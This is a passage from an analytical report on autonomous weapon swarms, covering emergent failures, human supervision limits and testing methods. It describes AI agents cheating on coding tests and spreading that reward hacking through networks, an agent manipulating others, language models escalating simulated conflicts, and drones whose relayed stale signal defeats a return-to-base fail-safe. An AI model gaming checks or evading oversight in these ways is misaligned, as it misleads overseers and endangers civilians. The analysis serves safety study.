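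With a lot of noise, the order parameter stayed near 0. As the researchers reduced the noise or packed in more points, the whole group began to move in one direction that nobody had chosen. Even at a density that gave each point only about one neighbour in range, they estimated that a very large group would become ordered once the random error fell below about 83 degrees to either side.

Physicists disagree about whether this change is abrupt. Vicsek and colleagues found that as noise falls below a critical level, order grows from zero without a jump, in proportion to the gap between the noise and that level raised to the power 0.45. The curve is steepest right at the threshold, so order at 1% below the critical noise is already about a third of what it is at 10% below. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) supports this view with simulations of up to 131,044 points. *Transient phases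 in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) cites later work that compares the change to a liquid turning into a gas. If that comparison is right, the group could show hysteresis, meaning that noise would have to fall below the level that destroyed order before order returned.

Near the threshold at which a group breaks up, a small change in noise or density can have a large effect. In a group of drones, jamming might add noise, and losses would reduce density. The group could keep its formation through several losses and then break up after one or two more, even if no surviving drone had a fault. The threshold also depends on the group's size and density, so engineers who found it for 20 drones could not assume it applied to 200.

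The Vicsek model shows that such thresholds can exist, but it can't locate one in a particular weapon, because real drones have destinations and do more than copy their neighbours' headings. A high order parameter also doesn't mean that the group is behaving correctly, since the drones can all fly in the same wrong direction.

### Failures without a faulty part

The computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul argued in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006) that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex and connected. He called on engineers to classify such failures and their causes. One of his examples was London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened because pedestrians adjusted their steps to its movement, which amplified it.

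Several kinds of failure in computer networks and groups of robots have plausible counterparts in weapons. The weapons examples below are illustrative.

| Type | What happens | Possible counterpart in weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Each machine waits for another, so none acts | Two drones each hold position until the other confirms a target |
| Livelock | Machines keep reacting to one another but make no progress | Two interceptors keep handing the same incoming missile to each other |
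| Oscillation | The group repeats a cycle | Drones rush east, leave the west uncovered, then rush back |
| Synchronisation | Machines that should act at different times fall into step | Launchers that should reload in turn all reload at once |
| Phase change | A small change in conditions transforms the group's behaviour | One more loss breaks up a formation |
| Self-sustaining overload | A brief disturbance sets off a feedback loop that outlasts it | Repeated messages clog the radio link after jamming ends |

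*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on robots that move goods, describes how these failures can lead to one another. Resolving a deadlock by changing which robot waits for which can create a second deadlock, and resolving the second can bring back the first. The robots then oscillate between the two.

Overload is a particular problem for a human on the loop because it can stop them from intervening. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) examines computer services in which some requests fail, users' machines resend them, and the extra traffic makes more requests fail. The service can stay overloaded long after the original problem has gone, even though each component is working correctly. If drones resend target reports in this way over the link that carries the supervisor's veto, a few seconds of jamming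 could block the veto for much longer.

Some critics doubt that emergent misbehaviour is more than a design mistake. In *11/3 Reviews*, a Brown University course discussion of Mogul's work, Gomez (2009) objected that programmers usually have an overall view of their system, so failing to predict its behaviour is no different from building something with a bug. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby suspects that the idea is "more glitter than substance", because people stop calling a behaviour emergent once they can explain it.

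But Rushby also explains why checking the parts isn't enough. Engineers might show that component A works with B and with C, without noticing that C disturbs A and B when all three are running. He notes that this is why American regulators certify only complete aircraft and engines. The automatic and standby settings that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 combined in a similar way.

Engineers can also verify every requirement they specified and still miss one that matters. In the farmyard example, the drones needed to keep the whole valley under watch, but no single drone could do that, so a specification written for one drone might omit it. It would be fair to call this omission a bug, but engineers would still have to examine the group to find it.

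### How one false identification spreads

A group of drones can cross a threshold in how far an error spreads. Suppose one drone mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher and shares the identification with 8 others. Each has a 10% chance of adopting the error, and each that does shares it with 8 more.

The first error produces 8 × 0.10 = 0.8 new errors on average. Those produce 0.64 more, and so on. The expected total, including the first drone, is

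1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 drones.

Now suppose the adoption probability is 0.15. Each error produces 1.2 new ones on average, so the number of errors tends to grow. After ten rounds, the expected total is 32 drones. About 65% of the time, the chain dies out by chance, usually early. In the other 35% of cases, it continues until it runs out of drones that haven't yet received the report. Errors tend to multiply when each one produces more than one new error on average, which with 8 recipients means an adoption probability above 0.125.

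A test of a drone flying alone would not measure this probability, because the drone would receive no reports. A better test would send one drone 100 false reports and count how many it adopted. Even then, a drone with a true probability of 0.15 would adopt 12 or fewer about a quarter of the time, and so appear to be below the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the network. If a radio upgrade let each drone share with 12 others instead of 8, drones with an adoption probability of 0.10 would also produce 1.2 new errors per error. The upgrade wouldn't change the software that recognises targets, so people might not think to test it again.

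The calculation assumes that each drone receives the report once and evaluates it independently. In practice, a drone might receive the same mistaken report from three neighbours and count it as three confirmations. Drones with the same software might also misidentify the tractor in the same way when they check with their own sensors. But a drone with a different sensor might recognise the tractor and send out a correction.

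Requiring a person to approve each attack doesn't stop such a cascade, and that person may take 32 reports of the same mistake for independent evidence.

### Tactics that nobody specified

Reynolds wrote his boids' rules himself. In reinforcement learning, designers write a scoring system instead, and the software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn higher scores. A group trained this way can develop tactics that its designers never considered.

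*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which simulated agents played hide and seek. The researchers rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. Although nobody rewarded the agents for using boxes or ramps, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over using ramps, and the hiders responded by putting the ramps out of reach.

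Weapons could learn useful tactics in the same way. For example, designers might train drones in a simulator, rewarding them for destroying radars and penalising them for losses. One drone might learn to act as bait so that a radar switches on and the others can attack it. But the drones might also learn to approach over a hospital, because the simulated air defences never fire there. Training would favour that route because it led to the fewest losses and the scoring system did not account for hospitals. The drones would not intend to use patients as a shield.

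Such tactics are harder to find than the effects of Reynolds's rules because they are spread across the many numbers that training has adjusted, so engineers can't read them in the code. Hammond and colleagues also describe the problem of *credit assignment*, in which it can be unclear whose action led to a success when several agents learn together. A drone might therefore keep a habit that coincided with a success but didn't cause it.

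How designers divide the reward also affects how a group behaves. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, agents had partly conflicting goals, and one learned to manipulate the others through a shared communication channel. Drones that all earn the same group score would have no such conflict, but designers would create one if they rewarded each drone for its own hits.

Software can also fail to coordinate because different designers trained it separately. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which cars move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without the specialised training. Each specialised model might have passed a test among cars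 that followed its own convention. Two allied armies could similarly find that their drones fail to coordinate the first time they operate together.

### When opposing systems meet

Enemies can't test their weapons together beforehand, as allies can, so each side's software reacts to an opponent that its designers have never fully observed. The two systems together may do something that neither side wanted.

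Suppose one side's system answers every attack with 0.9 times as much force, because its designers wanted it to calm things down, and the other side's system answers with 1.2 times as much. Each exchange multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the fighting escalates even though one side always replies with less force than it received. After ten exchanges, the force has more than doubled. At one second per reply, that takes 20 seconds, enough time for the supervisor in the earlier time budget to veto only two attacks. Neither side could have predicted the outcome from its own rule alone, because whether the fighting grows depends on both multipliers.

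CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a widespread worry about such "flash wars". The term echoes the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading worsened a sudden fall in American share prices.

The American research organisation RAND explored the idea in a wargame, an exercise in which people play the opposing sides. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues report that the speed of autonomous systems led to *inadvertent escalation*, in which a side acts deliberately but raises the level of conflict without intending to. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly attempts to de-escalate.

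The wargame shows that people who thought carefully about such a crisis could lose control of it without anyone choosing a bigger war. A single wargame can't show how often this would happen, because its outcome depends partly on what its designers assumed about the machines and on players who knew that nobody would die.

A 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, provides more direct evidence about software. Language models controlled eight simulated countries, and all five models tested escalated in some way, even from neutral starting conditions. The models are now old, and they acted as governments rather than guiding weapons. Hammond and colleagues also point out that sufficiently reliable AI might avoid some of the misjudgements that lead people into war.

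### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Much of the newest evidence on how behaviour spreads comes from AI agents that do office work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass them all only by cheating, for instance by making its program give the wrong answer in that one case. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

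When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats (34%) still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Imitation may not explain the whole rise, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. When honest agents posted warnings, the share who cheated after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.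 None of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

The most relevant finding for weapons is that the same model behaved very differently alone and in a group. A developer who tested single agents would have expected about one in 14 to cheat. In other respects, the experiments are weak evidence about weapons:

- The agents could copy a teammate's method and treat its acceptance as permission. A drone that receives coordinates and a label gets no such example to follow.
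- Every task was a programming problem that an agent could not pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.
- The results depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

The comparison would become closer if developers put language models in weapons, as the Russian freelancers whose project Anthropic reported were trying to do.

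Hammond and colleagues tested a simpler way for errors to spread. They had a language model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, each time in a different style. At first, a model using the articles answered about 96% of factual questions correctly, but by the eighth rewrite it answered fewer than 60% correctly. Military software wouldn't rewrite target reports in different styles, so this probably overstates the danger. But a report that several programs summarise in turn could still lose an important detail, such as that the original identification was uncertain.

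### Could a swarm choose its own tactics?

Michael Klare, in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, expects armed forces to give swarms an objective, such as destroying every radar in an area, and let the machines work out the tactics among themselves. He warns that a swarm might then destroy vital civilian infrastructure, or communications that an enemy also uses for its nuclear forces. He also wonders whether the swarm's "group-mind" could override an instruction to return to base after losing contact with its supervisors.

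Learned coordination could plausibly produce tactics that no commander had considered, and a scoring system that left out nuclear communications would give drones no reason to avoid them. But Klare's evidence doesn't support the idea of a group mind. He quotes a 2021 warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence about "untested complexities of interaction" between autonomous weapons, and adds in brackets that this means emergent behaviour. The commission's words could equally describe two opposing forces reacting to each other, without any swarm developing new behaviour.

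A sceptic could also reply that the groups in use today follow scripts, as the Ukrainian drones with Swarmer's software did. Klare accepts that most of the autonomous weapons under development in the United States will work in teams that people lead. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as rare and often tightly controlled.

Drones that follow a script can still show emergent behaviour, although there is no good evidence of a swarm choosing its own tactics in combat. Reynolds's boids, a simulation of flocking birds, followed three fixed rules and still surprised him. Experience with very small swarms is of limited use for predicting how larger ones will behave. In a swarm of three, each drone can share a mistake with only two others, so if each has a 0.15 probability of adopting it, one error leads to an average of 0.3 new ones. With the same software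 and enough links, a swarm of a hundred could be well over the threshold of one new error per error, above which mistakes can keep spreading.

Armed forces may even want some unpredictability. Daniel Trusilo, in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, argues that a swarm can become more reliable as a whole while its individual drones become less predictable, partly because the swarm is harder to defend against. This helps if the aim is to destroy most of the radars in an area, but the swarm's overall reliability does little to protect people who live next to whatever a single drone attacks.

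A group could also defeat a fail-safe without anything like a mind. Suppose each drone must return to base if it receives no signal from its supervisor for 30 seconds, and the drones relay this signal to one another so that hills don't block it. Then jamming cuts off the group from its supervisor but not the drones from one another. If the signal doesn't include the time it was sent, the drones may keep passing the last one around, and each will register that it is still in contact. A drone flying alone would return to base after 30 seconds, but the group would carry on with nobody able to stop it.

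## Can one person supervise a swarm?

In American field trials, one person gave orders to about a hundred robots, some of them simulated. But to stop a single wrong attack, a supervisor has to check what each robot is about to do, which is much harder than giving orders to the group.

### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of machines one person can supervise without neglecting any for too long. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person takes to assess the robot and give it new instructions.

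fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds. While one drone flies alone, the person has time to deal with four others, so the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. If a worse display doubles the interaction time to 30 seconds, the fan-out drops to 3.

The formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interactions take longer as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both gave numbers that were too high. They explain that a robot's ability to work alone sets only an upper limit, because people act on their own estimate of that ability. In the illustrative case, a supervisor who believed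 that each drone needed attention after 30 seconds would manage 3 drones instead of 5.

A more basic problem with using fan-out for weapons is that it measures how many machines a person can keep working well, not how many wrong attacks that person can stop. A drone that can search and attack for an hour without help has a neglect time of 3,600 seconds. If the supervisor looks at each drone for 15 seconds an hour, the fan-out is 241, meaning one person could keep 241 drones busy.

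The formula also assumes that robots work independently and need attention at different times. Members of a swarm react to one another, so several may need attention at once. Suppose five drones share a report of a rocket launcher and all propose attacks at the same moment. If the supervisor takes 15 seconds to review each proposal, the last review ends after 75 seconds. With a 30-second veto window, three of the five attacks go ahead without a completed review. An instruction to one drone can also change what the others do, so the supervisor has to check them too.

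### Ways to steer a group

*Robotic Swarms*, a brief by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that directly controlling every unit would be counterproductive and most likely impossible. As a swarm grows, people have to concentrate on the group as a whole. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) adds that only the individual machines physically exist, so many of the orders people give "the swarm" work indirectly, by changing how its members react to one another.

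The table compares four ways of steering a group. The examples are illustrative, and the last two columns describe what a typical design would allow while its communications link works.

| Method | Example | What the person can see | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a goal or area | Search this valley until noon | Areas covered and objects reported, but not where each drone will go next | The whole mission, or the search of one area |
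| Choose a programmed behaviour | Switch from searching to surrounding a building | Which behaviour is running, but not exactly how the drones will carry it out | The behaviour, by choosing another |
| Change a parameter | Increase the minimum distance between drones | The new formation, once the group has settled into it | Further change, though resetting the value may not restore the old formation |
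| Steer a few leaders | Fly one drone by hand while others follow | The leader's position and camera view, with less detail about the followers | The leader directly, and the followers only as they react to it |

Verbruggen expects that commanders in battle will most commonly control a swarm by choosing among programmed behaviours. The US Naval Postgraduate School was developing "playbooks" of such tactics when she wrote. Playbooks reflect what their designers had in mind, so a commander may find that no play suits the situation. Engineers mostly set a swarm's parameters during development, because the effects of changing them are hard to predict. Steering a swarm's leader by hand requires constant updates and almost no delay, which are rarely possible when communications are jammed.

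People can also steer a swarm by altering the environment its drones perceive, for example by adding a simulated predator for them to avoid. This requires a close understanding of how the swarm reacts, so Verbruggen considers it less suitable for novices.

None of these methods lets a person refuse one particular attack. That needs a separate command, which designers could easily get wrong because a main attraction of a swarm is that other members take over when one fails. If a supervisor orders a drone to break off its attack on a farmyard, the others may treat that drone as lost and send a replacement. A veto therefore has to apply to the target instead of the drone, and every member that might attack the target has to receive it.

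How hard it is for one person to supervise a swarm depends on how the swarm divides up its work. In a centralised swarm, one planner assigns the tasks, so a supervisor can veto them through the planner, but losing it can cripple the group. In a decentralised swarm, the members decide among themselves using local information. They can keep working with poor communications, but there is no single place to send a veto. Armed forces are drawn to decentralised swarms because they resist jamming, but Verbruggen notes that they are also less predictable. She cites researchers who suspect that it might be difficult even to abort a mission if such a swarm did something dangerous.

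### Orders that come too soon

When a supervisor spots a problem in a swarm, it may be better to wait than to act at once, as they should with most machines. An order that arrives before the swarm has settled can make it perform worse. Researchers call the benefit of waiting *neglect benevolence*.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a field in search of targets. Whenever someone ordered a new heading, each robot followed it with a random error. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its heading with those of its neighbours, much like the points in the Vicsek model, until the robots were all heading the same way. Each new order brought the errors back. People who gave frequent, short orders had more control over where the robots went, but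 the swarm became less cohesive.

The researchers also tested a delay of 10 seconds in each direction. People then gave an average of 18 orders instead of 28, and the swarm held together better, but they found only 16.7 of the 40 targets, compared with 19.9 without the delay. The experiment is good evidence that frequent orders can break up a swarm, but not that slow control is better overall. With the delay, a display that predicted where the robots would be raised the average to 18.9 targets.

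*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that the effect exists in a class of simple mathematical systems and shows how to calculate the best moment for an order. People can learn to judge that moment fairly well. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants redirected a swarm from one formation to another, and a display of how far its members had reached agreement could help them time the order.

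A supervisor with seconds to stop an attack can't wait for the swarm to settle. The risk of giving an order before then depends on what it tells the drones to do. An order to hold fire should work in any formation if each drone obeys it regardless of what its neighbours are doing. An order to turn back or regroup is riskier. In Verbruggen's example, a partly scattered swarm receives repeated orders to join up and breaks apart further as a result. Designers could reduce the danger by giving supervisors a separate hold-fire command, which would let them stop the attack immediately and move the drones later.

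Verbruggen suggests that swarms may not suit tasks that require time-critical decisions, which include many military ones. A separate hold-fire command would answer part of this objection, but it would still have to arrive in time. With the delays in Walker and colleagues' experiment, a planned attack would appear on the supervisor's screen 10 seconds late, and the hold-fire command would take another 10 seconds to reach the swarm. Even a supervisor who reacted instantly could stop only attacks that the drones had reported at least 20 seconds in advance.

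### The OFFSET trials

The best evidence outside the laboratory comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA envisaged small infantry units using swarms of 250 or more drones, according to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*. The final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two commanders from one team as they took turns in charge of its small aircraft and ground vehicles.

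The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and had no direct view of the robots. The team had prepared a mission plan in several phases. The commander started each phase and added orders, such as to survey a building. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a dispatcher, a program that passed these orders to the relevant vehicles and could also choose which vehicles to send. The vehicles planned their own routes, but the commander could select any vehicle and tell it to stop or return to the launch area.

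Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale of 0 to 100, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Adams and colleagues counted a score of 60 or more as overload. Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, showed overload. The share rose to 16% in the busiest 35 minutes, when the team launched as many vehicles as possible for visiting dignitaries. Adams and colleagues conclude emphatically that one person can supervise a swarm.

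The 3% average is a poor guide to whether a commander could have supervised weapons, because the overload came in long spells at bad moments. The longest lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, enough for 25 consecutive 10-second veto windows, while the commander was struggling with system failures. Another lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active.

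The figure of 100 robots also needs qualifying. On the visitors' day, one commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The total for the shift reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles working at once, all of them simulated. The team placed 140 real vehicles in the launch area for its last shift, but two commanders shared the work.

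Other people supported the commander by watching for safety hazards, changing batteries and relaying messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, an OFFSET team's 2023 account, divides the work among five roles and assigns mission planning and control of the swarm to different people. An army that counted only the commander would underestimate how many people such a swarm needs.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so a newly trained soldier would probably find supervising the swarm harder. The headset prevented the researchers from tracking the commanders' eyes, so they estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious gap because the task is largely visual. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and in a statement quoted by The Engineer, Adams called the work a first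 step, not a final solution.

### What the commander could see

OFFSET tested command of a swarm much more than judgement about targets. DARPA used printed QR-like codes to represent enemies, civilians and explosives. A vehicle read the code and looked up what it stood for, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a camera. Adams and colleagues accept that a system recognising real objects might make more mistakes and give the commander more work.

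The commander could rarely have checked a target by eye. The team had found live video of little use outdoors in earlier exercises, because the images were poor, the network had little capacity and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings there was no live video. A commander asked to approve an attack in those conditions would have had to rely mainly on the machine's label, so automation bias could easily have affected the decision.

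Even the positions on the map could be wrong. During one network problem, the data fell at least half a minute behind. The team kept sending out vehicles, although the commander knew that neither the display nor the dispatcher had an accurate picture.

Another incident, on a windy day, showed how this could delay an order to stop. Some of the older drones began to fall almost immediately after launch. The display was not updating, and the commander could not issue orders until the data returned. Other team members were asking for the drones to come back, and the commander had full authority to recall them throughout, but did not start doing so until about six minutes after launch.

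More recent laboratory work suggests that sudden changes in a swarm's size make it harder to follow. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones that flew by Reynolds's rules. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Changes of two or four drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, people did worse than when they had just watched a swarm of the same size. After a small decrease, they tended to report a higher workload than the new size alone would explain.

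A supervisor in combat could face both effects as drones crash and reinforcements arrive. But the study was small, and its task measured how well people follow moving dots, not how well they judge an attack. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often report a missing drone automatically. They also warn against looking for one manageable swarm size, because the limit varies with the task, the display and the swarm's behaviour.

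### Can a person approve each attack?

One person can approve each attack for some swarms, because the workload depends on how often the swarm proposes attacks, not on how many drones it contains. For example, if 100 drones search a region and find ten possible targets in an hour, and each review takes 15 seconds, the person spends two and a half minutes of that hour on approvals. If all ten targets appear at once, the last decision comes after two and a half minutes. That delay may be acceptable for parked launchers, but it is far too long for incoming missiles.

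One person can supervise a swarm's choice of targets only if the swarm does everything else by itself. Both OFFSET commanders said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". A workable arrangement would let software decide which drone goes where and leave only decisions about targets to the person. For each decision, the person would need evidence they could judge, such as a clear image, which the OFFSET network could seldom have delivered.

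When attacks come too fast for this, the person can supervise only the group. A good display could show where the swarm is, how many members are in contact, what they are doing and how old the information is. Showing what the swarm will do next is much harder. Verbruggen reports that people often judge a swarm by its visible shape, which doesn't always reveal how well it is performing, and that they can't easily see a group decision forming. Summaries such as heat maps can reduce the workload, but Hunt and colleagues note that people often still need to inspect individual machines to diagnose faults. A map also wouldn't show whether drones gathered over a target had separate evidence for it.

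*Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a November 2026 report on the use of swarms in emergencies, argues that meaningful control requires more than a human in the loop. It also depends on what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, whether operators can challenge and override it, and how their organisation judges their decisions. By those standards, the OFFSET commanders usually had good control over where the robots went, but they would have had little basis for judging whether any one target was labelled correctly.

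## How much can testing before deployment rule out?

Testing can reveal ways a group of weapons fails and put an upper bound on how often it fails in conditions like those of the test, but it can't cover everything the group might do. This gap matters more for swarms than for single weapons, because a swarm's supervisor will often be unable to check each attack and has to rely on what testers found beforehand.

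### Too many combinations to check

If each drone in a group is always in one of five states (searching, checking a report, attacking, returning, or out of contact), two drones have 5 × 5 = 25 joint states, and twenty have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. A computer that checked a million joint states every second would need about three years to check them all for twenty drones, and about 15 years for twenty-one.

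That figure counts only states at a single moment. It leaves out the order of events, which many failures depend on, as well as the terrain, the weather and the enemy.

If the drones are identical and only the number in each state matters, testers can reduce the 95 trillion joint states to 10,626. But these counts don't show which drones are near one another. In the farmyard example, the rush spread from neighbour to neighbour, so a test that ignored position could miss it.

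### What a clean record proves

Testers who can't check everything can take a sample. Let *p* be the probability that the group fails on any one mission. If missions are independent, the chance of *n* missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean missions, the bound is 1%, so an army could fly 1,000 missions and suffer ten failures without contradicting its test results. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 missions would take 30,000 clean missions.

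Each mission by the whole group has to count as one trial. If twenty drones fly 300 missions together, the testers have 300 trials, not 6,000, because drones on the same mission fly in the same weather, run the same software and are affected by one another's mistakes.

The bound also applies only to missions like the ones in the test. If 270 of the 300 missions took place over farmland and 30 over towns, the bound for towns alone is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%, and an army that expects to fight in towns should use that figure. After a software update, the earlier missions are evidence only about the previous version. Engineers then have to start counting again from zero, unless they can show that the update doesn't affect the behaviour in question.

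An enemy can invalidate the bound. Suppose the group fails whenever it meets a certain pattern of hot objects on the ground, which happens on 1% of test missions. An enemy who discovers this can lay out the pattern every day, and the failure rate could then approach 100%.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation makes 30,000 missions affordable, but most randomly chosen missions are uneventful. A deliberate search concentrates on the dangerous ones:

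1. Testers define a failure that a computer can measure, such as leaving half the valley unwatched for five minutes.
2. They simulate a varied batch of missions, changing the wind, the radio delays, the losses and the position of decoys.
3. The computer scores each mission by how close it came to the failure.
4. It makes small changes to the closest ones and runs them again, repeating this until a mission fails or the scores stop getting worse.
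5. Engineers replay any failure to find its cause, and add it to the tests that every later version must pass.

If the search finds nothing, testers can't use the 3 ÷ n rule, because they didn't choose the missions at random. They need a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

Simulation can also confirm a failure that another method has found. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues found several ways for a mathematical model of a robot swarm to break up. They copied the starting positions into a simulator and saw the same kind of break-up each time. They explain that ordinary simulation could miss such cases because each run, which in a typical study might follow 40 robots for 10,000 seconds, covers only a tiny number of the paths the swarm could take.

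### Live trials

A simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include. Live trials can expose problems nobody anticipated, such as the falling drones and delayed data in the OFFSET exercise.

Testers can run a live trial in stages. They fly one drone to learn its ordinary errors, then two together, then progressively larger groups. They predict the result of each stage with a simulator, so a mismatch reveals a mistake in the simulation. Then they repeat the flights while jamming the radio, sending false reports or disabling some of the drones.

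Tests should include drones that are only partly damaged. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes research in which a robot's partial failure caused more trouble than its total failure. For instance, when a drone crashes and stops transmitting, its neighbours can cover its area. A drone with a broken camera and a working radio may stay in place and keep reporting that its part of the valley is empty.

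The main drawback of live trials is their small number. At two missions a day, 300 clean missions would take five months, and a software update in the fourth month could restart the count. Live trials are also less realistic than they appear. OFFSET used printed codes to represent enemies and civilians. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes military swarm experiments in general as small and run in simplified environments.

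### Proving properties of a model

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. Engineers describe the group as a mathematical model with a finite number of states and write the property they want it to have as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then examines every possible path through the model. If the property fails on any path, the program returns that path as a counterexample.

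Dixon and colleagues used this method on the *alpha algorithm*, which is meant to keep a swarm together using short-range radio. Each robot moves forward until it has fewer than a set number of neighbours in range, then turns back. Once it regains contact, it turns in a random direction and moves forward again. The researchers wanted to prove that no robot stays out of contact forever.

The model was kept small by putting only two or three robots on a grid whose opposite edges join up. On a grid of 5 × 5 squares, with four directions and two modes of movement, each robot has 200 possible states, so two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million.

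When all the robots moved at once and each needed one neighbour, the property held for two robots but failed for three. In one counterexample, all three robots follow their rules, but two head north together while the third heads south. The third loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. The pair don't turn back, because each still has the other as a neighbour. Requiring two neighbours didn't solve the problem, because all three robots could then end up travelling in the same direction forever, with none of them in contact with both of the others.

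Researchers already knew about this flaw, and an improved version, the beta algorithm, was meant to fix it. The result is still good evidence that model checking can find emergent failures.

### From a few robots to any number

A proof about three robots doesn't automatically apply to thirty. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, looked for a group size beyond which the verification result stops changing. Their simplified model tracks a few robots individually and, for the rest, records which states are occupied but not by how many robots.

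Adding robots can make new behaviour possible, but the simplified model has only a finite number of states. In some swarms, a group of a certain size can already do everything the simplified model allows, and so can any larger group. Checking groups up to that size is then enough to cover every larger group.

For one version of the alpha algorithm, that size was three. The program took about nine minutes to establish this and 15 seconds to check the three-robot group, which failed. The algorithm therefore fails for every group of three or more. Checking larger groups one at a time would not have been feasible, because five robots already had about 10³⁴ joint states and the program ran out of time on seven.

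In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also from 2015, the same researchers asked whether every robot running the beta algorithm would eventually know that it was permanently connected to all the others, directly or through a chain of neighbours. They calculated a threshold of 16 robots and concluded that the property fails at that size and every larger one. So the improved algorithm doesn't guarantee a stable cluster either.

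The method can also establish that a swarm works. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) models robots that mark each square they visit and then move to the neighbouring square with the fewest marks. It shows that on a 5 × 5 grid, any group of at least 183 robots has at least a 99% chance of visiting every square within 13 time steps, or about four moves. The designer of the valley search would want this sort of guarantee. But 183 robots is a lot for 25 squares, although a smaller group might also be enough. On a 10 × 10 grid, the program ran out of time before it found a threshold.

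Other work covers tasks closer to what armed drones might do. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt's *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm* analyses flying vehicles that search for a target at an unknown location. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* studies how groups of any size reach agreement. A proof that drones will agree on whether an object is a rocket launcher would be useful, but they could all agree on the wrong answer.

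### What the proofs leave out

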